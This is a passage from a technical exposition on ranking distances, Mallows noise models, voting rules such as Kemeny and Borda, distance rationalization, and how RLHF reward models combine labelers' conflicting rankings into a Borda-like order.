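If labelers make their mistakes independently, the probability of a whole profile is the product of the probabilities of its reports:

φ^(total distance from T to the reports) / Zⁿ,

where n is the number of labelers. Since φ is less than 1, this is largest when the total distance is smallest. The median ranking is therefore the maximum-likelihood estimate, which means that the actual reports are more probable if it is correct than if any other ranking is. Under Kendall's distance, this estimate is the Kemeny ranking. The argument doesn't use the triangle inequality, so it also works for the squared rank distance, for which the maximum-likelihood estimate is the Borda order.

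The maximum-likelihood estimate can easily be wrong. In the seven-labeler example (three BAC, two ABC, two CAB), the total Kendall distance is 7 for ABC and 8 for BAC. If φ is 1/2, the reports are only twice as probable when ABC is correct as when BAC is. If all six rankings were equally likely beforehand, ABC has a 58 percent chance of being correct and BAC has 29 percent.

Under this model, each distance implies that different mistakes are common. The table gives the probability of four reports relative to that of the correct report, ABCDE. For each distance, φ is set so that a report that swaps two neighbors is half as probable as the correct one.

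| Reported ranking | Kendall | Footrule | Cayley | Ulam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACDE | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| BCDEA | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| EBCDA | 1/128 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| EDCBA | 1/1,024 | 1/64 | 1/4 | 1/16 |

A developer could test these predictions by giving labelers questions with known answers. If labelers exchange the first and last items about as often as they swap neighbors, that favors the Cayley distance over Kendall's. The choice of distance can change the result, since the seven reports give ABC under Kendall's distance and BAC under the Cayley distance.

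### The normalizing constant

The derivation requires Z to be the same whichever ranking is correct. Invariance under renaming guarantees this, because every ranking then has the same number of others at each distance. If a distance depends on the items' names, Z may vary with the correct ranking, and the median ranking may then not be the maximum-likelihood estimate.

Suppose reversed pairs count double if they include A, and φ is 1/2. If ABC is correct, the other five rankings are at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and Z is about 1.97. If BAC is correct, they are at distances 2, 2, 3, 3 and 5, and Z is about 1.78. Labelers are therefore right 51 percent of the time in the first case and 56 percent in the second. If eight labelers report ABC and seven report BAC, ABC is the median, with a total distance of 14 against 16, but the reports are about 12 percent more probable if BAC is correct. The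 smaller Z raises the probability of each of the fifteen reports, which outweighs BAC's larger total distance.

However, the distance in a noise model doesn't need to be symmetric, because the model only measures how far reports are from the truth. If the true ranking is ABCDE, the model can assign different distances to EABCD, where the worst item has risen to first place, and BCDEA, where the best item has fallen to last. *MoPLEx* (2026), a paper on training language models for several objectives, describes a Mallows model with an asymmetric distance. The model adds a penalty each time a labeler ranks an item directly above a better one. For five items, the penalty is 4 at the top of the list, then 3, 2 and 1 further down. EABCD has a penalty of 4 and BCDEA has a penalty of 1, so if φ is 1/2, BCDEA is eight times as probable.

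*MoPLEx* uses this measure because it penalizes mistakes at the top more heavily. But in a noise model, a large penalty means that a mistake is rare, not that it is harmful. If labelers often put a bad answer first, a model that gives this almost no probability will produce wrong inferences from their reports, however much the developer cares about first place.

### The best ranking and the best item

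The first item in the most probable ranking may not be the item most likely to be best. In the five-labeler example (three ABC, two BCA), the total Kendall distance is 4 for ABC, 5 for BAC, 6 for BCA and 9 for ACB. If φ is 0.8 and all rankings were equally plausible beforehand, ABC is the most probable ranking, at 31 percent. But B is more likely than A to be the best item, at 44 percent compared with 41 percent, because B comes first in two fairly probable rankings, BAC and BCA. Besides ABC, the only ranking that puts A first is ACB, which is improbable.

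B is more likely to be best when φ is above about 0.68, meaning labelers get fewer than about 59 percent of their comparisons right. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, 2012) describes the general pattern, which Young had already found. Kemeny's rule gives the most probable ranking at every noise level, but when there is enough noise, the Borda winner is the item most likely to be best. The paper extends this to finding the first k items in the correct order. Under high noise, the best method is the Borda count when k is 1 and Kemeny's rule when k covers the whole list, with a series of other rules in between. So if there is a correct ranking and labelers err as the Mallows model describes, the choice between Borda and Kemeny depends on how noisy the reports are and how much of the ranking the developer needs.

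### How many labelers a rule needs

Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah ask how many reports a rule needs to find the whole correct ranking with high probability, if mistakes follow the Mallows model with Kendall's distance. Kemeny's rule, with ties broken at random, needs the fewest. Many other rules do almost as well. They call a rule pairwise-majority consistent if it returns the ranking that agrees with every pairwise majority whenever such a ranking exists. For all these rules, the number of reports needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, and no rule can achieve slower growth.

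On average, the correct order of any two items leads the wrong one by at least a fraction 2p − 1 of the votes. The chance that the majority is wrong about a given pair falls exponentially as labelers are added, while the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of items. If p is 2/3, then by a standard bound, 123 labelers are enough for a 95 percent chance that the majority is right about every pair among ten items, and 208 are enough for a hundred items.

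Plurality orders items by their number of first places, and the number of labelers it needs to recover the full ranking grows exponentially with the number of items. Under the model, each item is φ times as likely to come first in a report as the item just above it in the correct ranking. If φ is 1/2 and there are twenty items, the worst item comes first in about one report in a million and the second worst in about two in a million. Plurality cannot order these two until at least one of them has come first in some report. It is much better at finding only the best item, which comes first in half of the reports, while the second-best comes first in a quarter. The Borda count uses every place in each report, and the number of labelers it needs grows at most slightly faster than the square of the number of items.

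### Other patterns of error

Real mistakes are unlikely to fit the Mallows model exactly, so Caragiannis and colleagues also consider a much weaker assumption. They assume only that rankings closer to the truth are more likely than those farther away, and that equally distant rankings are equally likely. They call a rule accurate in the limit if its probability of returning the correct ranking approaches 1 as the number of labelers grows.

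They compare the pairwise-majority rules with a second family, the position-dominance consistent rules. One item position-dominates another if more labelers rank it in their top k, for every k smaller than the number of items. If this relation orders all the items, every rule in this family must return that order. The family includes the Borda count, plurality and Bucklin's rule.

No rule belongs to both families. Suppose four labelers report ABC, two report BAC, three report BCA and two report CAB. Pairwise majorities give ABC, since A beats both B and C by 6 to 5 and B beats C by 9 to 2. Position dominance gives BAC, since B has five first places to A's four and C's two, and nine labelers put B in the top two, compared with eight for A and five for C.

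Whether these rules find the truth depends on which rankings are near it. Consider all rankings within some distance k of the correct one:

- A distance is majority-concentric if, for every k and every two items, at least half of these rankings have the two items in the correct order.
- A distance is position-concentric if, for every k, every shortlist length and every two items, at least as many of these rankings have the better item on the shortlist as have the worse one. For each shortlist length and pair of items, there must also be some k for which strictly more do.

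Caragiannis and colleagues prove that all pairwise-majority rules are accurate in the limit for every noise model that fits a given distance if and only if that distance is majority-concentric. The same holds for position-dominance rules and position-concentric distances.

The proof of the first theorem pairs up rankings. Suppose the correct ranking has A above B. If the distance is majority-concentric, we can match each ranking that has A above B with one that has B above A and is at least as far from the correct ranking, and so no more probable. The correct ranking is strictly more probable than its partner. Adding up the probabilities shows that a labeler is more likely to put A above B than the reverse, so with enough labelers the majority is right.

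Kendall's distance, the footrule, and the maximum displacement distance (the largest number of places that any item moves) all meet both conditions. Under all three, swapping two correctly ordered items never brings a ranking closer to the truth.

The Cayley and Hamming distances are not position-concentric. Suppose ABC is correct. B comes first in BAC and BCA, and C comes first in CBA and CAB. Under both distances, BAC and CBA are equally far from ABC, and so are BCA and CAB. Labelers are therefore as likely to put B first as C, and plurality does no better than chance at ordering the two, however many labelers there are. Pairwise majorities still work with three items, because both distances are then majority-concentric. If labelers do mix up answers regardless of place, a developer can use Kemeny's rule but should not rely on counting first places.

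*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) excludes both distances from the class it favors, arguing that they usually come from combinatorics rather than decision theory. That is a fair account of their history, but whether labelers make the mistakes these distances imply is an empirical question.

### The most frequent ranking

A developer who doesn't know which distance fits could look for a rule that works under all of them. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah show in *Modal Ranking* that returning the most frequent report is such a rule. The correct ranking is at distance 0 from itself and every other ranking is farther away, so the correct ranking is the most probable report under any distance. With enough labelers, it will also be the most frequent. This rule is the same as taking the median under the discrete distance.

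Caragiannis and colleagues also prove that no other rule in a large family, which includes nearly all the common ones, is accurate in the limit under every distance. For example, suppose the correct ranking is BAC, and labelers report BAC with probability 4/9, ABC with 3/9 and ACB with 2/9. They construct a distance that fits these probabilities. Kemeny's rule returns ABC because most labelers put A above B, even though BAC is the most frequent report.

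With few labelers or many items, the rule is useless because hardly any two reports are the same. Under the Mallows model with Kendall's distance, ten items and φ = 1/2, only about one report in 300 is exactly right. Among 30 labelers, the chance of at least one correct report is about 10 percent, although their pairwise votes contain much information about the order. The rule is more practical with three or four responses and a thousand labelers. But it isn't monotone, so moving an item up in a report can lower it in the result. Caragiannis and colleagues reply that conditions like monotonicity were meant for combining opinions, not for finding a correct answer.

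### Protection against the worst case

Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2016), in *Voting rules as error-correcting codes*, assume only that the reported rankings are on average at most some distance t from the true ranking. They assign no probabilities to the errors and allow any that stay within this limit, including errors chosen by an opponent. Any ranking whose average distance from the reports is at most t could therefore be the true one.

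By the triangle inequality, any two of these candidates are at most 2t apart, so every candidate, including the median, is within 2t of the truth. Procaccia and colleagues choose the ranking whose largest distance to any candidate is as small as possible. For Kendall's distance, the footrule, the maximum displacement distance and the Cayley distance, no rule can guarantee much better than 2t in general. For example, if half of the labelers report ABCD and half report BACD, the reports' average Kendall distance from either ranking is 1/2, and we cannot tell from the reports which is correct.

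In their five-vote example, two voters report ABC, one reports ACB, one reports BAC and one reports CAB. They set t to half the largest possible distance, so t is 1.5 for Kendall, 2 for the footrule and 1 for the other two.

| Distance | Possible correct rankings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall (t = 1.5) | ABC, ACB, BAC | ABC |
| Cayley (t = 1) | ABC, ACB, BAC | ABC |
| Footrule (t = 2) | ABC, ACB | ABC or ACB |
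| Maximum displacement (t = 1) | ABC, ACB | ABC or ACB |

The distance determines whether BAC could be correct, and whether ABC is the only result or ties with ACB. The difference is modest, since A comes first in every result. The difference also depends on the choice of t. Procaccia and colleagues say they scaled t this way only for illustration.

They tested the method on two sets of rankings that other researchers had collected from online workers. In one, the workers ranked four pictures by the number of dots. In the other, they ranked four positions of a sliding-tile puzzle by how far each was from the solution. Each set had four levels of difficulty, with 40 profiles of about 20 votes at each level. The worst-case method came closer to the correct ranking than eleven common rules, including Kemeny's and the Borda count, under all four of the distances they used to measure error.

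However, the method had an advantage, because the researchers gave it the true average error of each profile, which they could calculate only because they knew the correct answers. It still did best when they gave it a moderate overestimate, but an underestimate sometimes made it worse than the other rules. If t is too low, the method guarantees only that its result is within four times the true average error. A developer therefore needs a good estimate of labelers' accuracy to use it, for example from earlier questions with known answers.

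### Who looks unreliable

Developers also use known answers to decide which labelers to trust. Suppose the correct ranking is ABCDE, one labeler reports BCDEA and another reports EDCBA. Their Kendall distances from the correct ranking are 4 and 10, but their Cayley distances are 4 and 2. A developer who drops the labeler farther from the correct ranking would drop the second under Kendall and the first under Cayley.

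The ranking EDCBA might also mean that the labeler misunderstood the instructions and ranked the answers from worst to best. If the same person does this every time, the developer can reverse their reports and recover the intended rankings exactly. A distance score alone shows how wrong a report is, but not what kind of mistake caused it.

Reliability scores can also become voting weights. If each labeler has their own φ, the maximum-likelihood estimate minimizes the sum of the labelers' distances, each multiplied by that labeler's log(1/φ). With two options, this gives the weights in Young's central bank example. Since the estimate of φ depends on the distance, the choice of distance affects both how much a disagreement counts and which labelers get more weight.

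*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates reliability scores for labelers in MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between model responses. The average score is 0.646, and most labelers score between 0.5 and 0.8. Most of the labelers with scores below 0.4 had judged too few examples for a stable estimate, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a labeler is unreliable.

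When there are no known answers, a developer may measure a labeler's reliability by their distance from the consensus. In the five-labeler example, this makes the two labelers who report BCA look less reliable than the three who report ABC. If the same minority disagrees on many prompts, its weight keeps shrinking, whether its members are careless or have different values.

### Evidence about labelers' mistakes

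Sports and food rankings provide some evidence about which distance fits. *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* (Alimohammadi and Asgari, 2025) raises each rank difference to a power α, sums the results, and estimates α from the data. A power of 1 gives the footrule and 2 gives the squared rank distance. The estimate was 1.10 for experts' rankings of ten college basketball teams and 0.44 for football. A move of nine places therefore adds about 11 times as much to the distance as a move of one place in basketball, but only 2.6 times as much in football. For people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the estimate was 0.76, with a large margin of error.

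The fitted distance usually predicted new rankings slightly better than Kendall's. In basketball, it got 59.9 percent of pairs right, compared with 56.4 percent for Kendall's, and the gain was under one percentage point for football and sushi. With 100 teams, the estimated power was almost 0, so any change of rank adds about the same amount to the distance. That makes it close to the Hamming distance, although the calculation did not allow moves of more than seven places. These estimates come from disagreements among experts or differences in people's tastes, so they don't directly measure error.

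Alimohammadi and Asgari also prove that within this family, the median converges to the correct ranking as the number of labelers grows, even with the wrong power. The choice of power therefore matters less when there are many labelers, provided their mistakes follow a model of this kind.

A Mallows model with a single φ predicts the same error rate for every pair of responses, but judgments of language models' outputs suggest that labelers often don't make mistakes this way. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts. The amount of disagreement varied widely, and on some pairs the labelers were split almost evenly among all the options. Some of this is probably taste, but labelers may also make more mistakes when two responses are nearly equal in quality. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) calls this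 pattern more realistic than a uniform error rate and uses it in simulations, but doesn't measure it. A distance based only on ranks cannot reproduce the pattern, because ranks don't show how close two neighboring responses are in quality.

A more serious problem is that mistakes may lean in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases where the same person had rated very similar material twice. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of model responses, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 percent of cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the figure was 36 percent. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

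In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the labelers gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. This doesn't prove that the lower ratings were mistakes, and it concerns ratings, not rankings. But if inconsistent labelers do tend to underrate harm, a Mallows model with a distance that is invariant under renaming doesn't fit them, because it implies that swapping a harmful answer and a safe one in the correct ranking wouldn't change how likely labelers are to misorder the two. If labelers underrated harm strongly enough, the majority would be wrong, and adding more labelers of the same kind would make the wrong result look more certain.

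A consensus ranking that stays the same when the data are resampled is weak evidence that the model is right. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) fits a Mallows model with Kendall's distance to 15,000 judges' rankings of five language models. The consensus was the same in all 1,000 random resamples of the data. This shows that the data were sufficient to settle the ranking under Kendall's distance, but it does not test whether Kendall's distance describes the judges' mistakes.

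### Disagreement about values

The main objection to this approach is that disagreement about values is not error. If three labelers report ABC and two report BCA because they want different things, φ does not measure anyone's accuracy. Adding labelers then reveals more about what the recruited people want, which may differ from what others want.

The median can still be a reasonable compromise if its distance measures what people object to. The calculation of how many labelers are needed is also still useful, because a random sample can estimate what the majority of a larger population prefers. The number needed then grows logarithmically only if the majorities are not too narrow, but opinions can be divided much more evenly than the Mallows model allows.

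People can also be unsure of their own preferences. Procaccia and Shah, in *Optimal Aggregation of Uncertain Preferences*, represent each voter's preferences as a probability distribution over rankings and look for the ranking that minimizes the expected total Kendall distance. They show that they need only know, for every pair of items, how likely each voter is to prefer one to the other. Kemeny's rule then applies, with the sums of these probabilities in place of vote counts.

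They also apply the Mallows model to this case, with each voter's reported ranking at the center instead of a shared truth. The result can differ from the Kemeny ranking of the reports. In the five-labeler example with φ = 1/2, each of the three labelers who report ABC really prefers A to B with probability 2/3. Each of the two who report BCA prefers B to A with probability 16/21, which is higher because C lies between them. B therefore has about 2.52 expected votes against A's 2.48, and the best compromise is BAC, even though most labelers reported ABC. BAC is also the best compromise for any other φ above about 0.38.

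So a larger gap between two items makes it less likely that the labeler really has the opposite preference, which is another reason to count the places between them, as the Borda count does. Like Maskin's defense of the Borda count, this argument fails if C is a near-copy of B.

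## Can every voting rule be given a distance?

Choosing a distance leads to a voting rule, and the distance shows which disagreements that rule treats as serious. If this also worked in reverse, one could find the distance behind any voting rule and use it to identify the rule's value judgments. Voting theorists call the search for such a distance "distance rationalization". The search nearly always succeeds, which makes it difficult to infer a rule's value judgments from the distance it finds.

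The method starts from profiles with an obvious outcome, which form a consensus class. *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules* considers four:

- **Strong unanimity.** All labelers report the same ranking.
- **Unanimity.** All labelers put the same item first.
- **Majority.** More than half of the labelers put the same item first.
- **Condorcet.** There is a Condorcet winner.

One then chooses a distance between profiles, such as the sum of the distances between each labeler's rankings in the two profiles. An item's score is the distance from the actual reports to the nearest profile in the class where that item is the obvious winner. The item with the lowest score wins, because making it the obvious winner requires the smallest change to the reports.

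### One distance, four rules

Under Kendall's distance, each score is a number of adjacent swaps. Making all labelers report a ranking R takes as many swaps as the total Kendall distance from R to their reports, so strong unanimity selects the Kemeny winner. Under unanimity, an item at rank k in a report needs k − 1 swaps to reach the top. Its score is therefore its rank sum minus the number of labelers, and the item with the lowest score is the Borda winner.

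The Condorcet class gives Charles Dodgson's rule, which elects the item that needs the fewest swaps to become a Condorcet winner. In the nine-labeler cycle (four ABC, three BCA, two CAB), A needs one swap, B two and C three. The majority class gives a variant of the Borda count that, for each item, adds up swaps only for the bare majority of labelers who rank it highest.

| Consensus class | Rule | Swaps in the five-labeler example | Swaps in the seven-labeler example |
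|---|---|---|---|
| Strong unanimity | Kemeny | A 4, B 5, C 10 | A 7, B 8, C 13 |
| Unanimity | Borda | A 4, B 3, C 8 | A 5, B 6, C 10 |
| Majority | Majority variant of Borda | A 0, B 1, C 4 | A 2, B 1, C 4 |
| Condorcet | Dodgson | A 0, B 1, C 4 | A 0, B 1, C 4 |

B wins the five-labeler example (three ABC, two BCA) under unanimity, and the seven-labeler example (three BAC, two ABC, two CAB) under majority. A wins in every other case. Someone who prefers B in the first example can still accept that all reversed pairs count equally. They may just think that people agree once they share a favorite, however they rank the other items.

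### The triviality result

Lehrer and Nitzan proved in 1985, and Campbell and Nitzan more generally in 1986, that almost every voting rule can be given a distance. The rule only has to elect the obvious winner in every profile of the consensus class and make each item the sole winner in some profile.

Hadjibeyli and Wilson (2016), in *Distance rationalization of social rules*, give a short construction that works for any such rule. It puts two different profiles at distance 1 if the rule elects a single item in one of them and that item also wins, alone or tied, in the other. All other pairs of different profiles are at distance 2. The triangle inequality holds because no distance exceeds 2 and any detour has two steps of at least 1 each. A profile outside the consensus class is then at distance 1 from the consensus profiles won by the items that the rule elects, and at distance 2 from the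 other consensus profiles. The nearest consensus profiles therefore always have the right winners.

The construction works even for an absurd rule. Suppose a rule elects everyone's first choice if all the reports are identical, and otherwise elects the item ranked last most often. In the seven-labeler example it elects C, which five labelers put last. The constructed distance from the seven reports is 1 to the profile in which everyone reports CAB and 2 to the profile in which everyone reports ABC.

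Some rules can produce a tie even when everyone submits the same ranking. Under the veto rule, for example, the item with the fewest last places wins, so if everyone reports ABC, A and B tie. Such a rule can still be given a distance if the consensus class contains exactly the profiles in which the rule elects a single winner. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) makes a similar point about elections where people approve candidates instead of ranking them.

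The existence of a distance therefore explains nothing about a rule. One must already know who wins under the rule to calculate the constructed distance, so the distance only restates the results. *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules* shows that a fast way to compute this distance would also give a fast way to find the winners. Since finding the winners under Kemeny's rule is NP-hard, its constructed distance is hard to compute too, whereas Kendall's distance between two rankings is easy to compute.

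The result is much less of a problem for median rankings, because Kendall's distance, the footrule and the others compare two rankings without reference to any voting rule. But some voting rules cannot be expressed as medians. In the five-labeler example, the median under every distance is the majority's report, ABC, but the Borda winner is B, so no distance between rankings always has the Borda winner at the top of its median.

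### Distances built voter by voter

In *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko respond to the triviality result by restricting which distances are allowed. They think an election's outcome should depend on the votes in a simple and transparent way, so they use what they call votewise distances. These apply a distance between rankings to each voter separately and then combine the results, for example by adding them or taking the largest.

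With Kendall's distance and the unanimity class, if we take the largest of the distances for the individual rankings instead of adding them, the Borda count is replaced by a rule that elects the item whose worst rank is best. In the five-labeler example, this is B, which nobody ranks below second.

The restriction excludes the single transferable vote (STV), which repeatedly removes the item with the fewest first places until one is left. An example shows why STV does not fit the unanimity class. If two labelers report ABC, two report BCA and one reports CAB, STV removes C, the fifth labeler's vote passes to A, and A wins by 3 to 2. If the fifth labeler reports CBA instead, that vote passes to B, and B wins.

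If the distance is invariant under renaming, the distance needed to raise an item to first place depends only on its current rank. Let it be p from second place and q from third. In the first profile, A's score is 2q + p and B's is 2p + q, so A can win only if q is less than p. In the second, A's score is 3q and B's is 3p, so B can win only if p is less than q. No such distance can satisfy both conditions.

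A similar argument covers strong unanimity and the majority class. It also covers any way of combining the distances that treats voters alike and never gives a smaller result when one of the distances grows. The Condorcet class cannot be used because STV does not always elect a Condorcet winner. If four labelers report BAC, two ABC and three CAB, A beats both others head-to-head but has the fewest first places, so STV removes it first. Meskanen and Nurmi found a distance for STV in 2008, but it is very complicated and not votewise.

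This does not make STV a bad rule, since votewise distances are not the only natural ones. Young's rule elects the item that becomes a Condorcet winner after the fewest voters leave, and the maximin rule elects the item that becomes one after the fewest voters join. Counting voters who leave or join is easy to understand, but it compares profiles with different numbers of voters. *Rationalizations of Condorcet-Consistent Rules via Distances of Hamming Type* (2010) derives both rules from the Condorcet class. It also shows that an earlier distance for Young's rule produced a different rule, so even experts can mistake which rule a distance gives.

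### Different distances, same rule

With the unanimity class, adding up votewise distances gives a scoring rule whenever the distance stays the same when items are renamed. A scoring rule gives an item a fixed number of points for each rank. The distance from a vote to the nearest ranking with a given item at the top depends only on that item's rank in the vote, so subtracting this distance from a constant turns it into points. Conversely, every scoring rule arises this way. For any system of points, the distance between two rankings can be the sum, over all items, of the absolute difference between the points an item gets in each. With 10, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, the distance for raising an item to the top is then 18 from second place and 20 from third.

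Some scoring rules can be given a distance only if different rankings are allowed to be at distance 0 from each other. *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules* shows that a scoring rule has a true distance only if first place earns more points than second, which excludes the veto rule.

Since only the distance needed to move an item into first place matters here, distances that encode very different value judgments can give the same rule. Under the footrule, moving an item from rank k to first place adds a distance of 2(k − 1), twice as much as under Kendall's distance, so the result is again the Borda winner. Hadjibeyli and Wilson note that the two distances also agree for the Condorcet class, where both give Dodgson's rule. They differ for strong unanimity, where one elects A and the other B in the seven-labeler example.

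Under the Cayley and Ulam distances, one exchange or one move, respectively, raises any lower-ranked item to the top. The shortest distance to a ranking with that item on top is always 2 under the Hamming distance and 1 under the discrete distance. All four distances therefore lead to plurality, but they differ on whether a full reversal is worse than a single misplaced item, so voting by plurality does not commit a person to either view.

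Even strong unanimity does not always produce an informative distance. *Good Rationalizations of Voting Rules* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2010) constructs a distance whose median always has a plurality winner at the top. For three items, BCA, CAB and ACB are at distance 1 from ABC, while BAC and CBA are at distance 2. In the seven-labeler example, the median is BCA, with a total distance of 7. B has the most first places, but nobody reported BCA, and that ranking puts the Condorcet winner last. The distance also treats dropping the best item to last place as less serious than swapping the top two, a judgment unrelated to counting first places.

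### Kemeny's rule and maximum likelihood

Elkind and colleagues propose a stricter test. A rule passes if the same function serves both as its distance from strong unanimity and as the measure of error that makes the rule's result the maximum-likelihood estimate. Of the four rules they compare, only Kemeny's passes.

The Borda count's measure of error, the squared rank distance, is not a true distance. Plurality fits both approaches, but with a different function for each. If three labelers report ACB and two report BCA, ranking the items by number of first places gives ABC, while the median under every distance is ACB, the majority's report. STV has no suitable votewise distance.

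This favors Kemeny's rule over those three, but other medians share the advantage. *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules* adds the footrule median to the list, and the same reasoning covers the median under any distance that is invariant under renaming. The test therefore cannot help anyone choose between Kendall's distance and the footrule.

### Properties that carry over

A voting rule inherits some properties from the votewise distance used to define it. The rule treats voters alike if both the consensus class and the method of combining the individual voters' distances do. It is neutral if the consensus class is neutral and renaming the candidates doesn't change the distance between rankings.

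Other properties depend on the combination of consensus class and distance. With the unanimity class, adding up distances always gives a rule that satisfies reinforcement for winners, because the nearest unanimous profile for a combined group consists of the nearest ones for its parts. This is not guaranteed with strong unanimity, and Kemeny's rule is a counterexample.

The majority class can violate an even weaker condition, that copying every report the same number of times should not change the winner. Suppose one labeler reports CBDA and another ABDC. A majority of two labelers is both of them, so under Kendall's distance B needs two swaps to be ranked first by a majority. A and C each need three, so B wins. If each report appears three times, a majority is four of the six labelers. B now needs four swaps, but A and C still need only three, so A and C tie for first place.

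A rule that uses Kendall's distance is monotone under both strong unanimity and unanimity. Moving an item up one place brings a report one swap closer to every ranking with that item first, and at most one swap closer to any other ranking. The footrule lacks this property, and its median is not monotone. Dodgson's rule uses Kendall's distance but is not monotone either.

### The average over random profiles

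A 2024 result seems to challenge the thesis in another way, by suggesting that the choice of rule hardly matters. In *An indifference result for social choice rules in large societies*, Bednay, Fleiner and Tasnádi measure a rule by the average distance between its result and the reports, and then average this over random profiles. If voters draw their rankings independently, all rankings are equally likely, and renaming the items doesn't change the distance, then every rule that treats voters alike approaches the same average as the number of voters grows without limit and the number of items stays fixed.

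That includes a rule that always returns ABC and ignores the votes. With three items and many voters, each of the six rankings makes up about a sixth of the votes, so every possible result is about equally far from them, at an average Kendall distance of 1.5. With two items and 10,000 voters, the votes are like 10,000 coin tosses. The larger side will have about 5,040 votes on average, so the majority result differs from 49.6 percent of the votes and a fixed result differs from 50 percent.

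The result covers many distances, including the squared rank distance, because it requires only a weakened triangle inequality. For distances that depend only on rank differences, it is enough that each item is equally likely to have each rank. The voters must still be independent. Bednay and colleagues say that their result also covers the case where every possible tally of the votes is equally likely, but this is a mistake because voters are not independent in that case. With two items, for example, the share of voters who prefer A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so majority rule would disagree with a quarter of the voters on average, and a fixed answer would disagree with half.

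When some rankings are more likely than others, rules can differ in average distance even in the limit. Suppose reports follow the Mallows model with Kendall's distance, φ = 1/2 and ABC as the correct ranking. Always returning ABC gives an average distance of about 0.9, and always returning CBA gives about 2.1. Bednay and colleagues prove that every rule that treats voters alike ends up with an average distance between those of the best and worst fixed answers.

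They suggest that their indifference result could count in favor of plurality because plurality is simple, but it would equally favor not holding a vote. If opinions are spread evenly over all rankings, there is no shared preference to find, and we can infer little from the result about groups that lean one way.

It also gives no information about a particular profile. In the seven-labeler example, the average Kendall distance is 1 for ABC and 2 for CBA. Results with nearly the same average distance can still put different answers first, as ABC and BAC do.

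### What can be read off a distance

A voting rule alone does not determine a distance, so it does not reveal one set of judgments about which disagreements are serious. A more limited claim survives, which starts from a distance between rankings and from two further choices: that agreement means everyone reporting the same ranking, and that the distances are added up. A labeler who reports X then supports the result R over the result S by

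d(X, S) − d(X, R).

If the number is negative, the report counts in favor of S. For the seven labelers, the choice between ABC and BAC depends on the two who report CAB. Each of their reports favors ABC by 1 under the Kendall and Ulam distances, neither ranking under the footrule, and BAC by 1 under the Cayley and Hamming distances. Both labelers prefer A to B, so a developer who wants a fair compromise has good reason to reject a distance that counts their reports in B's favor.

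## What reward models do with labelers' rankings

Developers of language models usually fit a reward model to labelers' comparisons and then train the language model to produce responses that it scores highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They rarely choose a distance or a voting rule, but fitting the reward model still combines conflicting rankings into one order. Under ideal conditions, that order has the smallest total squared rank distance from the labelers' rankings.

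### From rankings to scores

OpenAI's InstructGPT is a well-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt because this produced comparisons faster than showing one pair at a time. The developers split each ranking into pairs, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons and four gave 6. When they shuffled the comparisons from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted, learning the training examples too closely to judge new ones well. They therefore processed all the comparisons from one prompt together and averaged them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains this averaging, without which a prompt with nine responses would have counted six times as much as a prompt with four.

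Developers still collect rankings, though not always to train a reward model. OpenAI used its 2025 survey to look for possible changes to the Model Spec, its written rules for how models should behave. In the CoVal follow-up, OpenAI also asked participants to rate six criteria that a response might meet, each from −10 to 10. The sign showed whether a participant favored or opposed a criterion, and the size showed how much they cared, which a ranking does not record.

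Developers no longer need labelers' opinions for some tasks that a program can check, such as coding, formal proofs and exam questions. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) attribute the greatest advances in reasoning and tool use to training on such tasks. Labelers' rankings matter most for tasks that a program can't check, such as creative writing, long research reports and questions of value.

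The usual reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a labeler prefers response x to response y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)). Here r(x) is the score of x, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the labeler prefers x with probability 50 percent, and if x scores 1 point higher, the probability is 73 percent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable.

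Developers then train the language model to produce responses with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. In the ideal case, the new probability of each response is its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is its score, and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A weaker penalty means a larger β.

### Why the scores follow the Borda order

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that this procedure amounts to a Borda count when labelers disagree. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof and trace its main equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

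Write P(x, y) for the share of labelers who prefer x to y, and suppose that every pair comes up equally often. The best scores minimize the sum, over all ordered pairs, of

−P(x, y) × log σ(r(x) − r(y)).

If r(x) rises slightly, the two terms for x and y change at the rate σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x, y), which is the predicted share minus the actual share. At the minimum, these differences must cancel out for each response x:

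sum of σ(r(x) − r(y)) over all y = sum of P(x, y) over all y.

So the model predicts exactly as many wins for each response as it really gets, counting a 60 percent share as 0.6 of a win. If we add half a win to both sides for a comparison of x with itself, the left side becomes the sum of σ(r(x) − r(z)) over all responses z. This sum is the same increasing function of r(x) for every response, so one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has more wins.

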